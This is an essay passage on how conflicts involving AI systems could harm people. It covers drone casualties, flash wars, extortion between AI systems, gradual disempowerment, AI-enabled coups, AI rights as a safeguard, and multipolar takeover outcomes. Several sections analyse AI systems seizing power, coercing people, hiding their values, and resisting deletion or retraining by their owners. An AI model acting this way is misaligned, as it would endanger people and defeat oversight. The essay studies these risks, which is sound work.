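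Human Rights Watch said fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet, so it had no data on them and relied mostly on the opinions of scholars and officers, and on what drones had done by then. There is now much more evidence about drones. Short-range drones killed 418 civilians in Ukraine from January to June 2026, according to Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026). UN monitors had counted 395 such deaths over the war's first three years and two months, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). The later monthly figures in the table also come from the UN monitors, as reported in Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) for July and UA.NEWS's *Russian shelling claimed the lives of 328 people in September* (2026).

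| Period | Civilians killed by short-range drones | Civilians injured | Killed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 to April 2025 | 395 | 2,635 | About 10 |
| January to June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 | About 70 |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 | 111 |
| September 2026 | 87 | 475 | 87 |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 | 68 |

July was the worst month on record for casualties from these drones. The decline since then may not last. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine thinks a local ceasefire near Oleshky partly explains why casualties fell in the Kherson region in October. The monitors count only the cases they can verify and have little access to occupied territory, so the true numbers are probably higher.

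These figures show that cheap drones have become a serious danger to civilians near the front, but not that drones have replaced soldiers and shifted the danger onto everyone else. Soldiers still make up most of the war's dead by almost any estimate. Across the country, missiles and long-range drones caused 55% of civilian casualties in October, compared with 19% for short-range drones and 18% for glide bombs. One of the war's deadliest attacks on civilians came on 2 November, when several bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha where people had gathered for aid. The mission's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026) reports that Ukrainian authorities put the toll at 72 dead and four missing, and that the mission had confirmed dozens of the dead were civilians.

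The figures are also hard to reconcile with Human Rights Watch's hope that soldiers' empathy will protect civilians. People steer most short-range drones, yet many civilians who fled the front describe feeling hunted while they shopped for food, cycled or walked their dogs, according to the mission's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026). If they are right, a human pilot with a clear view often didn't protect them. Human Rights Watch's warning that distance makes killing easier fits these accounts better. Arkin might reply that an army could program a robot to refuse to attack civilians, but an army that lets its pilots hunt them is unlikely to do so.

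The closest thing to a test of full autonomy is a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A New York Times investigation, reported in AFP's *UN rights chief ‘horrified’ by reports of fully autonomous killer drones*, found that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station but that it had picked its exact target there, probably the propane tanks. Experts who examined the wreckage found none of the usual equipment for communicating with an operator. Irtafax (2026), a Ukrainian-language news site, notes that nobody has independently confirmed that the drone was fully autonomous. Even if it was, a person chose to send it to a petrol station used by civilians.

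The pattern extends beyond Ukraine. Drones have become the leading cause of civilian deaths in some of the current wars examined in *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council. The report attributes much of the harm to how armies fight, including broad definitions of a military target and the deliberate infliction of suffering, so better machines alone would not remove it.

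### War by accident at machine speed

All of these attacks were deliberate, but people could also die in a war between machines that nobody had decided to fight. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre compares this danger to the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010.

Investors were already nervous that day because of Greece's debts. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm set it to target 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

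High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly passed them on to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their holdings grew by only about 200. This activity made the market look busy, so the first program sold even faster. Prices fell further, and many traders' systems shut down, which left fewer buyers. The disruption spread to individual shares. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index of big American companies was down about 9% on the day. Some shares briefly sold for one cent, and others for $100,000.

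At 2:45, software at the exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers came back and prices began to recover. By three o'clock most shares were trading near their earlier prices, and the exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most extreme prices.

Each program followed its rules, and the crash came from the way those rules interacted. Scharre thinks automated forces could get caught in a similar spiral, which he calls a flash war. Rival armies keep their programs secret, so nobody can test beforehand how they will react to each other. Armies also try to deceive each other's systems, as traders do. An American court later convicted a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of misleading other traders with fake orders, including on the day of the crash.

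Small differences in the rules could matter a lot. If each side's system answers every attack with one that is 20% stronger, the attacks are about 38 times as strong after 20 exchanges. If both sides answer with attacks that are 20% weaker, the fighting falls to about 1% of its original strength. If one side's attacks are 20% stronger and the other's 20% weaker, the fighting still dies down, because each pair of exchanges multiplies its strength by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. One cautious side could therefore be enough to prevent a flash war, unless the other side's system is much more aggressive than the first side's is cautious.

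Real fighting is slower than trading. Missiles take minutes to reach their targets, and ammunition runs out. In a 2020 test in Arizona, the US Army took about 20 seconds to go from detecting a simulated enemy to sending firing instructions to its artillery, according to Truthdig's *The Dangers of Fighting Wars With AI*. People could still notice a problem and intervene, but no exchange could pause both sides at once, and deaths could not be reversed the way trades can be cancelled. An American government commission on AI recommended building "automated escalation tripwires" into such systems, but a tripwire on one side helps less if the other side keeps attacking.

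People may also intervene too late because they trust the machine. Feldman and colleagues describe how operators gradually hand over responsibility to systems that usually work, and they name this trust as one factor in American Patriot missile strikes on friendly forces in Iraq. They also apply the theory of "normal accidents", which sociologists developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to this theory, accidents are more or less inevitable in systems whose parts are closely connected, react quickly to one another and are hard to understand. Two opposing automated armies would fit that description well.

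In the Truthdig article, the security scholar Michael Klare extends Scharre's comparison to nuclear war. The US military is building a network, JADC2, that would collect data from sensors across its forces and recommend which weapon should attack each target. Klare imagines a clash with China near Taiwan in which the network orders heavy attacks on Chinese bases and command systems, China hits American bases in return, and the network responds with small nuclear weapons. He cites General John Hyten, then the second-highest officer in the US military, who said in 2020 that the network and the nuclear command system were "intertwined".

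However, sharing data does not amount to permission to launch. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a person involved in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, the general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, was enthusiastic about military AI but told Klare in 2019 that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause. Klare's scenario would therefore require a big change in policy, or a president who approved whatever the network recommended. The second seems more plausible, because a president, like the commanders Davidovic describes, might see only what the system shows. If Klare's scenario happened, most of the dead would be people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

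### Side effects of a war between AI systems

AI systems at war could also kill people without being hostile to them or even detecting them, if the systems had no reason to preserve what people need to live. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) raises the possibility that such a war could leave behind an environment that people cannot survive.

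People need air, clean water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can cope with many conditions that would kill us. Critch and Krueger argue that most of the states the Earth could be in are therefore deadly to humans. They call an AI system prepotent if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and people couldn't stop it. They think that if someone deploys such a system without working to make it safe, it will probably bring about one of these deadly states.

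They also expect more than one powerful system to exist, because whoever builds the first has an incentive to sell copies, and competitors have an incentive to build their own. To show how competition could cause unintended harm, they imagine that half of all people suddenly become able to think a thousand times faster. The result might be wonderful, but if polluting industries sped up most, they could wreck the environment very quickly. The new imbalance of power might also tempt people to seize control by force.

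The argument about fragility is weaker than it looks, because counting possible states doesn't show which are likely. Most possible arrangements of a house's bricks are heaps of rubble, but most houses stand for decades. A war would start from the Earth as it is, and most wars damage only parts of it. In 1991, retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, and the smoke blackened the sky over the region for months. Some scientists had feared it would cool the climate far beyond the Gulf, but most of the smoke stayed too low in the atmosphere to do so.

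The amount of harm therefore depends heavily on the size of the forces involved. An AI system with today's industry could do about as much damage as a state. One that controlled thousands of times as many factories might darken the sky just by producing weapons, or burn fuel and dump waste on a scale no human economy has reached. Its rival might have to do the same to keep up, even if both would have preferred a cleaner planet for their own reasons.

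Critch and Krueger also describe a more hopeful view, that people will coordinate as they have before. Scientists discovered in 1973 that certain chemicals used in fridges and spray cans damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed on a treaty to phase them out. Fourteen years was quick by diplomatic standards, but it would be far too slow if a war between AI systems could do decades' worth of damage in a year. People would also need some way to enforce a treaty on systems they couldn't stop, although the systems might comply if both benefited.

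### Threatening people to move a rival

A system that cares about people would try to avoid this kind of damage, but a rival that doesn't care about them could gain by threatening their lives. Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, identifies threats as one way conflicts between powerful AI systems could go catastrophically wrong.

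Suppose system A wants a city's people to live, and system B wants A's computer chips. B threatens to cut off the city's water unless A hands some over. If A values the city at 10 and puts the chance that B will follow through at 50%, it should be willing to give up chips worth less than 5. If A didn't care about the city, B couldn't get any chips this way and would have no reason to make the threat.

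Criminals already put this kind of pressure on organisations that look after people. In February 2024, hackers crippled Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments and prescriptions in the United States, and patients struggled to get their medicines. Change Healthcare's parent company paid a $22 million ransom, and a second group then demanded more money for the same stolen data.

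A could try to protect the city by never giving in. Suppose B gains 4 if A gives in and loses 1 if it carries out the threat. If B expects A to give in 60% of the time, making the threat is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2 to B. If B expects A to give in only 10% of the time, it is worth 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5, so B is better off not making the threat.

But B may not believe that A will refuse, or it may have committed to the threat before it found out. Clifton is particularly concerned about commitments. AI systems might bind themselves more firmly than people can, for instance by letting others inspect their code. This could help them make deals, but it could also lead one system to commit to carrying out its threats while the other commits to ignoring them. The city would then lose its water, although neither system wanted that.

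The record of human hostage-taking is not reassuring either. The United States has long refused to make concessions to kidnappers, but a RAND study by Brian Jenkins (2018) found little evidence that this deters them from taking Americans. Such policies also seem to make hostages less likely to be freed. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman, found that jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from continental Europe, where several governments reportedly pay, but only 25% of their American hostages. Kidnappers often can't tell a hostage's nationality in advance, though, and some kill for publicity. An AI system could be better informed and more calculating, so a firm policy might deter it more.

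### Surrogate goals and their weaknesses

Clifton discusses another remedy, which Tobias Baumann proposed in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018). A's designers would give it a surrogate goal, an extra goal that doesn't matter to anyone else. In Baumann's example, the goal is to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere of one exact size. B could then threaten to make such a sphere instead of threatening to cut off the city's water. A would give in to this threat exactly as often as to the original one. When A refused, B would make the sphere, and the city would keep its water.

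B still expects to gain 2 from its threat after switching, provided that making the sphere takes no more resources than attacking the city. A still hands over just as many chips, so the surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion, but the people in the city are much better off because failed extortion no longer harms them.

For this to work, B has to believe that A treats the sphere like the city. If B suspects a trick, it will keep threatening the city. A's designers also have to match the two goals closely. If A gives in more readily over the sphere, B can extort more from it than before, and if A gives in less readily, B has a reason to go back to threatening the city. Such precision may be out of reach, since it is hard to put even a simple goal into an AI system. A might also decide later that the sphere is silly and stop caring about it.

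Even a perfect surrogate goal protects only against threats. It doesn't help if B wants to destroy the city's power station because the station feeds A's data centres, or if B wants the land. B could also threaten the people who own or run A, who care about the city and not a sphere. Threats against a sphere might also become more common, because they don't provoke the outrage and retaliation that follow threats against a city. A could then lose more chips overall, even as fewer people came to harm.

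Finally, B might refuse to switch until A offers something in return, because it knows that A badly wants it to threaten the sphere and not the city. The two systems would then have to bargain over which threat B should make, and that bargaining could fail like any other.

### How a human stake changes a bargain

Fearon's model can show both effects of caring about people. In this example, A and B are equally strong, so each has a 0.5 chance of winning everything. If they count only lost machines, A loses 0.08 of the prize by fighting and B loses 0.02. In the second row of the table, A also counts the people who would die, as a further loss of 0.20. In the third row, B counts them as well. The last column assumes the systems settle halfway between the limits.

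| Who cares about the people | Least that A accepts | Most that B concedes to A | Width of the range | A's share if they split it evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Only A | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

When only A cares, the range of peaceful deals becomes three times as wide, which makes war less likely, but all the new deals are worse for A. B can also increase A's losses by putting more people in danger, and then ask for still more. When both care equally, the range is widest of all, and A's concern no longer puts it at a disadvantage.

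The numbers are invented, and real systems might not split the difference. But the example suggests that developers who expect their AI system to face a ruthless rival have an uncomfortable incentive to build one that cares less about people, or hides how much it cares, because it could get better terms. Hiding it is safer for people, as long as the rival believes the pretence, because a system that truly cared less would have less reason to avoid a war that killed them.

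## Whether being needed protects people

An AI system that doesn't care about people still has a reason to keep them alive, and perhaps content, if they run its power stations and repair its robots. A government that depends on its citizens to fight and pay taxes has a similar reason to treat them tolerably.

Being needed could protect people in two ways. They could bargain, offering their help in return for pay, votes or safety, and a bargain can improve their lives for decades. They could also refuse a particular order, such as one to fire on a crowd, without asking for anything, though a refusal may only stop one massacre.

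### What rulers have given in return for soldiers

In *Forged Through Fire* (2017), the political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth trace such bargains from ancient Athens to the twentieth century. Athens relied on its poorer citizens to row its warships, and those citizens gained a large say in its politics. Many kings in early modern Europe could hire mercenaries, so they needed money more than men. They bargained with landowners and merchants, who wanted secure property, and gave the poor very little. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth think ordinary people gained the vote mainly when armies needed them in huge numbers.

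Britain fits this account. In 1914, about four in ten British men could not vote. In February 1918, with millions of men in uniform, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, to younger men who had served in the war, and to most women over 30.

In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), a study of 20 countries over two centuries, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found a similar pattern in taxes. Governments raised taxes on the rich most when they fought wars with mass armies. Giving more people the vote had little effect by itself. Scheve and Stasavage explain this by an argument about fairness, that a state which conscripts poor men to fight should also take more of rich men's wealth. In the United States, the top income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, then fell to 25% by 1925.

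This evidence has limits. The First World War coincided with strong labour movements and a fear of revolution, so it is hard to isolate the effect of conscription. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it was at peace. Being needed was also not enough by itself to win people political rights. The Soviet Union conscripted about 30 million people in the Second World War without offering them free elections. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet most of those in the South couldn't vote until 1965.

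Whether armies need so many people depends partly on technology. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Scheve, Stasavage and Massimiliano Onorato examined 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Railways made mass armies practical by making it possible to move and feed them. Accurate missiles later made large concentrations of troops less useful. Robots would probably continue this trend. A war between machines would still require engineers and chip makers, but they would be a small group and might bargain only for themselves. The gains of 1918 spread widely because millions of families had sent someone to the war.

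### When soldiers refuse

On 11 March 1917, soldiers in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, fired on crowds protesting against bread shortages and the war, killing dozens of people. The next morning, men of the Volynsky Regiment, which had done some of the shooting, refused to go out again. They killed their commander and went to the neighbouring barracks to win over other regiments. By one common count, about 67,000 soldiers had joined them by evening. The tsar sent troops from the front, but they never retook the city, and he abdicated on 15 March.

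Refusal failed in Beijing in 1989. General Xu Qinxian, the commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the protesters who had occupied Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. His army went in without him, alongside units from other parts of the country, and the troops killed at least several hundred people. The Chinese leaders had plenty of other officers and enough time to find them, whereas in Petrograd the refusal had spread through the garrison before the tsar could bring in anyone else.

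A refusal therefore matters most when a plan needs everyone to obey. Suppose a coup requires ten commanders, each with a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 35%. But suppose an AI system needs only one person to plant a device and can ask 29 people, the median number of applicants for a job on RentAHuman. Even if each has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one accepts is 95%. Refusals are much more likely to stop an AI system that depends on the only crew able to run a power station than one that recruits strangers for small jobs.

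Companies can refuse too. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, the Pentagon pressed the AI company Anthropic to drop the limits that kept its model Claude from powering fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered Claude's removal from all military systems. The refusal kept Claude out of fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon had already given contracts to several developers, so it could turn to another one.

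### How automation could remove these checks

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence governments and markets in two ways. They do so deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because governments and markets need human work, which is easy to overlook because no economy or state has ever run without it. The paper argues that people could lose both kinds of protection without any AI system rebelling. As AI systems take over the work, a government will have less to lose by ignoring its citizens.

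The need for police and soldiers protects people most. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government can't mistreat its security forces or their families too badly, because those forces could overthrow it or let others do so. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse orders. Replacing them with machines would remove both restraints, and better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began. Rivalry between states would speed up the change, since a government that kept people in its army and offices could fall behind one that replaced them. Citizens could therefore lose influence in every country involved in an AI arms race, including the one that won it.

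To show what this might look like, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes on their citizens' work. The evidence that oil makes governments less democratic is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked many countries over long periods for *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such general effect. Qatar also does not fit the theory easily, because its citizens live well although foreigners do more than nine-tenths of the work. The economy would stop without the foreign workers, but they have far fewer rights than citizens because Qatar can send them home and hire others.

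Critics have replied that people would notice what was happening and use their remaining power. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies that AI systems would run and people would own. In response to the worry about disempowerment, it argues that people will keep the right to vote and to regulate AI. But Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue while AI systems draft the laws, interpret them and advise the politicians. A vote also gives people less power if no human soldier or official has to carry out the result.

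In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. In reality, people organise against changes that threaten them, and expectations about AI could set off major conflicts before the technology arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect people to win, because Kulveit and colleagues argue that strikes, protests and boycotts would gradually stop working. Jedlička's objection is therefore most convincing about the early years, when opponents of automation could still stop the work.

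Others accept the argument and propose remedies. *Position* (2026) calls for a tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process, and argues that governments should pass it before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. Such a tax could pay for welfare, but it would also give governments an income that doesn't depend on their citizens' work, which is what makes rentier states worrying. The tax would protect people better if they owned the revenue in a way that a later government couldn't easily undo.

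People can also depend on an AI system. If hospitals, banks and power grids rely on it, people may be able to switch it off but not dare to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends separate backup systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and rehearsals of the changeover. Without these, an AI system's threat to stop working could be more frightening than a strike by the people who maintain it.

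### Coups without soldiers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a faster loss of these checks in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep working. AI systems could do the work of both for a very small group. The paper describes three dangers. A head of government or of an AI company could deploy systems that are loyal to that person instead of the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people then use, including military robots. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup and build weapons.

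Their remedies would partly replace human refusal with machine refusal. Developers would train AI systems not to help with coups, outside experts would check them for hidden loyalties, and no one would have sole access to the best systems. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues similarly propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders. Machines could be more reliable than soldiers in one respect, since they have no families to threaten. But the Chinese government had declared martial law before its troops opened fire in Beijing, so a machine that simply followed the law might have taken part. Whoever controls the training could also remove the refusal from every copy at once, whereas each of the tsar's regiments could refuse separately.

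A person who seized power in this way would have few human soldiers or officials left to check the AI systems, so he would have to trust that they were loyal to him. If they had goals of their own, they might let him remove everyone who could resist them and then remove him. This danger could deter a careful plotter, but an impatient one might ignore it, especially if he believed a rival was about to try the same.

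### Whether trade could keep the peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Goldstein argue more hopefully that AI systems that want human labour would have a reason to keep the peace if the law let them trade for it. Salib is a law professor, and Goldstein is the philosopher who listed the conditions for a war between AI and humanity.

Salib and Goldstein start from the current law, under which an AI system is its owner's property. Suppose the system has goals that its owner doesn't share. The owner will want to delete or retrain it, because the time it spends on its own goals is wasted for the owner. The system will want to prevent this, and since the police and the government would take the owner's side, it has to fear people in general. Each side also has reason to defeat the other completely, because an opponent that was only partly defeated could strike back. Salib and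 Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | 5,000 for people, 0 for AI |
| People leave AI alone | 0 for people, 5,000 for AI | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI leaves them alone, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. People do better by attacking either way, and so does the AI. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

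A peace treaty wouldn't protect the two sides, because if one broke it by destroying the other, nobody would be left to sue. Salib and Goldstein propose small, ordinary contracts instead. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In their example, an honest exchange is worth 3 to each side. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5. With a court that enforces contracts, cheating is worth only 2, so both sides honor the contract.

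Each exchange earns each side only 3, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, while an attack ends all future trade. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001. If both expect to trade for longer than that, neither gains by attacking a partner who wants to go on trading. The AI also needs property rights, because otherwise people could confiscate what it earned. It needs the right to sue for damage as well, or people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted bad terms.

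Even then, peace is not guaranteed, because each side has to believe that the other prefers trade. If people expect the AI to attack, they still do better by attacking first, since a payoff of 1,000 is more than nothing. Salib and Goldstein think that granting these rights in advance would help, because people would have to give something up to do it, which would show what they intend.

The evidence offered for this argument comes from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have had less violence between the two groups. In an experiment by Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. But all these people could expect to need trading partners for the rest of their lives. And heavy trade between Britain and Germany did not prevent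 them from going to war in 1914.

### Why an AI system might still hire people

Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems could still gain from paying people to work even if the systems did everything better, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose a lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. Half an hour of the lawyer's time is worth $500, so she saves $200 by hiring the accountant, even though she is faster. Likewise, an AI system whose chips were extremely valuable for its main goal might pay people to maintain its server racks instead of using computing time to steer robots.

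Being needed protects people only if the AI system is short of something that people don't need themselves. People can live without advanced chips, so a system short of chips can gain by employing people. But people need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that a system short of it might do better to take over the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". This is a serious problem in a war, because rival AI systems would probably attack each other's power stations, which could make energy the scarcest resource.

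### What happens when the need runs out

The trade argument also depends on how long the AI system expects to need people. Suppose that after each exchange there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it no longer needs them. It can then expect about 1,000 exchanges, worth 3,000 in total, so an attack worth 5,000 looks better. Salib and Goldstein leave such discounting out of their simple model and suggest that it would generally just require more exchanges. But if the future is uncertain enough, no number of exchanges will make trade worth more than an attack. Larger exchanges would help, because the choice depends on whether all the expected trade is worth more than taking everything now.

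A known end date for the trade is even worse. Once the remaining trade is worth less than 5,000, the AI system gains by attacking. People who foresee this have a reason to attack a little earlier, which gives the system a reason to attack earlier than that, and so on back to the present. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation in their model requires a game with no fixed end. Forecasts of when AI systems could become self-sufficient differ by decades, and in this model that uncertainty helps sustain cooperation.

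The AI system could also spend its earnings on robots that make people unnecessary. Salib and Goldstein suggest slowing this down with legal duties. For example, the law could forbid AI systems from getting better at tasks that people still do more cheaply, and courts could fine or exclude those that disobeyed. An AI system with property would have something to lose by disobeying. But a country that enforced such a rule would hold back its own AI systems, and rival countries might not do the same.

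Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as a single player. If there are two rival systems, trade could protect people from one but make them a target for the other. If system A depends on a town's technicians, it has a reason to defend the town, and system B has a reason to bomb it. In March 1942, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, calculated that British bombers could make about a third of Germany's population homeless, and expected this to break people's spirit. The bombers aimed at workers' districts because German industry needed the workers.

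An army needs its soldiers, but it still sends them into danger. About one in eight of the men who served in the British army in the First World War died. The war helped to bring the survivors the vote, so British working men benefited as a group, but this didn't protect the men who were killed. An AI system that needed human fighters would similarly try not to waste their lives, but it would still use them in ways that got some of them killed.

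### What the Tlaxcalans received

The Tlaxcalans, who supplied many of the warriors with whom Cortés conquered the Aztecs, show what can happen to a useful ally after a victory. They did better than most of their neighbours. The Spanish crown gave many towns to individual conquerors, who could demand tribute and labour from them, but in 1535 it promised that Tlaxcala would never have such a lord. It also gave Tlaxcala a coat of arms and the title of loyal city. Native nobles continued to govern it through their own council.

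The Tlaxcalans had to keep defending these privileges. Their leaders claimed that Cortés had promised them freedom from tribute, but the crown collected maize from them every year. They also had to send labourers to the new Spanish city of Puebla. Charles Gibson, in *Tlaxcala in the Sixteenth Century* (1952), describes how the Tlaxcalans sent delegations to Spain to ask for better treatment, and how Spanish settlers and their cattle still spread onto their land. Epidemics killed most of the population, which left fewer people to supply the maize and labour.

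The Tlaxcalans' leverage partly returned when Spain needed them again. In 1591, the government wanted loyal settlers on its violent northern frontier, and about 400 Tlaxcalan families agreed to go. In return, they received freedom from tribute, their own land, and the right to carry arms and ride horses.

Huejotzingo, a nearby town, had also helped Cortés but was rewarded less. In 1560, its council wrote to King Philip II that the town had fed and fought for the Spaniards, and complained that it now owed more than 14,000 pesos a year in tribute. The council thought its people had served Spain at least as well as the Tlaxcalans. Past service evidently mattered less than being able to help again and to keep pressing the claim.

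A human ally of an AI system could be in a weaker position than Spain's native allies were. The Spanish crown still needed native farmers, miners and frontier settlers for centuries after its victory, and it wanted to look like a Christian government that kept its word. An AI system might need its human allies only until its rival was gone. After that, it might keep its promises to protect its reputation with other AI systems, but only if any remained whose opinion mattered.

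### The conditions under which need protects

Being needed protects people if they can withhold their help, act together, and cannot easily be replaced. In the 1780s, sugar planters in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, depended entirely on enslaved Africans but still worked many of them to death, because the planters could punish anyone who stopped working and buy replacements from the slave ships.

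In August 1791, enslaved people in the north of the colony rose up together. By 1793, France was at war with Britain and Spain, and both the French and the Spanish wanted the rebels as soldiers. Spain recruited Toussaint Louverture, one of the rebels' ablest commanders. Léger-Félicité Sonthonax, the French commissioner in the north, was badly short of troops and proclaimed an end to slavery there in August 1793. The government in Paris abolished slavery throughout the French colonies in February 1794, and Louverture changed sides a few months later. The former slaves could now withhold their help by fighting for someone else, and the French had no other army nearby.

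Peace with Britain allowed France to send troops across the Atlantic again, and in 1802 Napoleon Bonaparte sent an army that captured Louverture. Black soldiers who had been serving under the French turned against them when they learned that Napoleon was restoring slavery elsewhere. Yellow fever killed much of the French army, renewed war with Britain cut off its supplies, and Haiti declared independence in 1804. Its people kept their freedom after France stopped needing them because they still had weapons and could organise.

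Rival AI systems could likewise improve people's position by competing for their help. But they could also undermine each of the conditions. A system that controlled food or money could make it too hard for people to stop working. One that read everyone's messages could prevent a strike. Robots or workers in another country could replace those who stopped working.

Some people would also have far more leverage than others. The engineers at an advanced chip factory might meet all three conditions for years, especially if they could shut the factory down and nobody else knew how to restart it. Children and retired teachers have no labour that an AI system needs, so they would be safe only if the engineers bargained on everyone's behalf or if they were protected by something other than being needed.

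## Whether rival AI systems would spare people or settle without them

People who have nothing to sell to AI systems, such as children and retired teachers, might still be safe if rival systems restrain one another. One system might defend them because it cares about people. Others might leave them alone because robbing them would undermine the rules that keep peace among the systems. But rivals could also settle their conflict with a deal that takes what belongs to people.

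### Why several rivals might be safer than one victor

In a draft paper on whether the future will be unipolar or multipolar, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, it has a 10% chance of being aligned, but if many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be. People could also form coalitions with systems that don't share their values, as small countries gain influence through alliances.

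How much this helps depends on how many friendly systems people need. The table gives the chances if ten systems survive and each independently has a 10% chance of being aligned.

| Aligned systems that people need, out of ten | Chance of having at least that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.2% |

Ten rivals are therefore much safer for people than a single victor if one friendly system is enough to protect them, but slightly more dangerous if three are needed. One friendly system could be enough to feed everybody, since people need little compared with what such systems could produce, but defending people against the other nine would be harder.

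A flaw that makes one system misaligned could also affect all the others, because developers use similar methods and much of the same data. In the extreme case, either all ten systems are aligned or none is, and people's chance of being spared is 10% however many systems survive.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also worry that people could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AI systems. They tentatively prefer many systems to one, but accept that a high enough risk of lasting war could make it safer to gamble on a single victor. For example, if rivals otherwise left people in peace but there were a 5% chance each year of a war that killed everyone, people's chance of surviving 45 years would be below 10%.

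### Whether more than one AI system would survive

The first powerful system might eliminate its rivals before they could protect anyone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose a simple test for this. The leading system needs some time to plan and carry out an attack. The next system starts later, by a certain lag, and then needs time to build a defence. The leader wins outright if

attack time < lag + defence time.

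If the attack takes 30 days, the second system is 15 days behind, and its defence takes 3 days, the defence is ready on day 18 and both systems survive. If the attack takes 6 days and the second system is 60 days behind, the leader wins long before its rival can act. The time a system needs to become powerful makes no difference, as long as it is the same for both.

Nobody knows any of these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also work with probabilities. In the 30-day case, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3% if the standard deviation is 3 days each for the attack time and the lag, and 1 day for the defence time.

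They suspect that the actual numbers favour the leader, because cyberattacks tend to beat defences when both sides have invested little. Suppose a network has 100 flaws that are equally hard to find. If the attacker finds one and the defender finds and fixes one, the attacker's flaw is still open 99% of the time. If the defender has found and fixed 90, it is still open only 10% of the time.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) gives reasons to expect several survivors: diminishing returns to intelligence, physical limits on adding hardware, and narrow gaps between competitors. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes a scenario with two American companies only a month behind the leader. But even a month is a long lag by this test, because with a defence time of 3 days, those companies' systems would survive only if an attack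 took more than 33 days.

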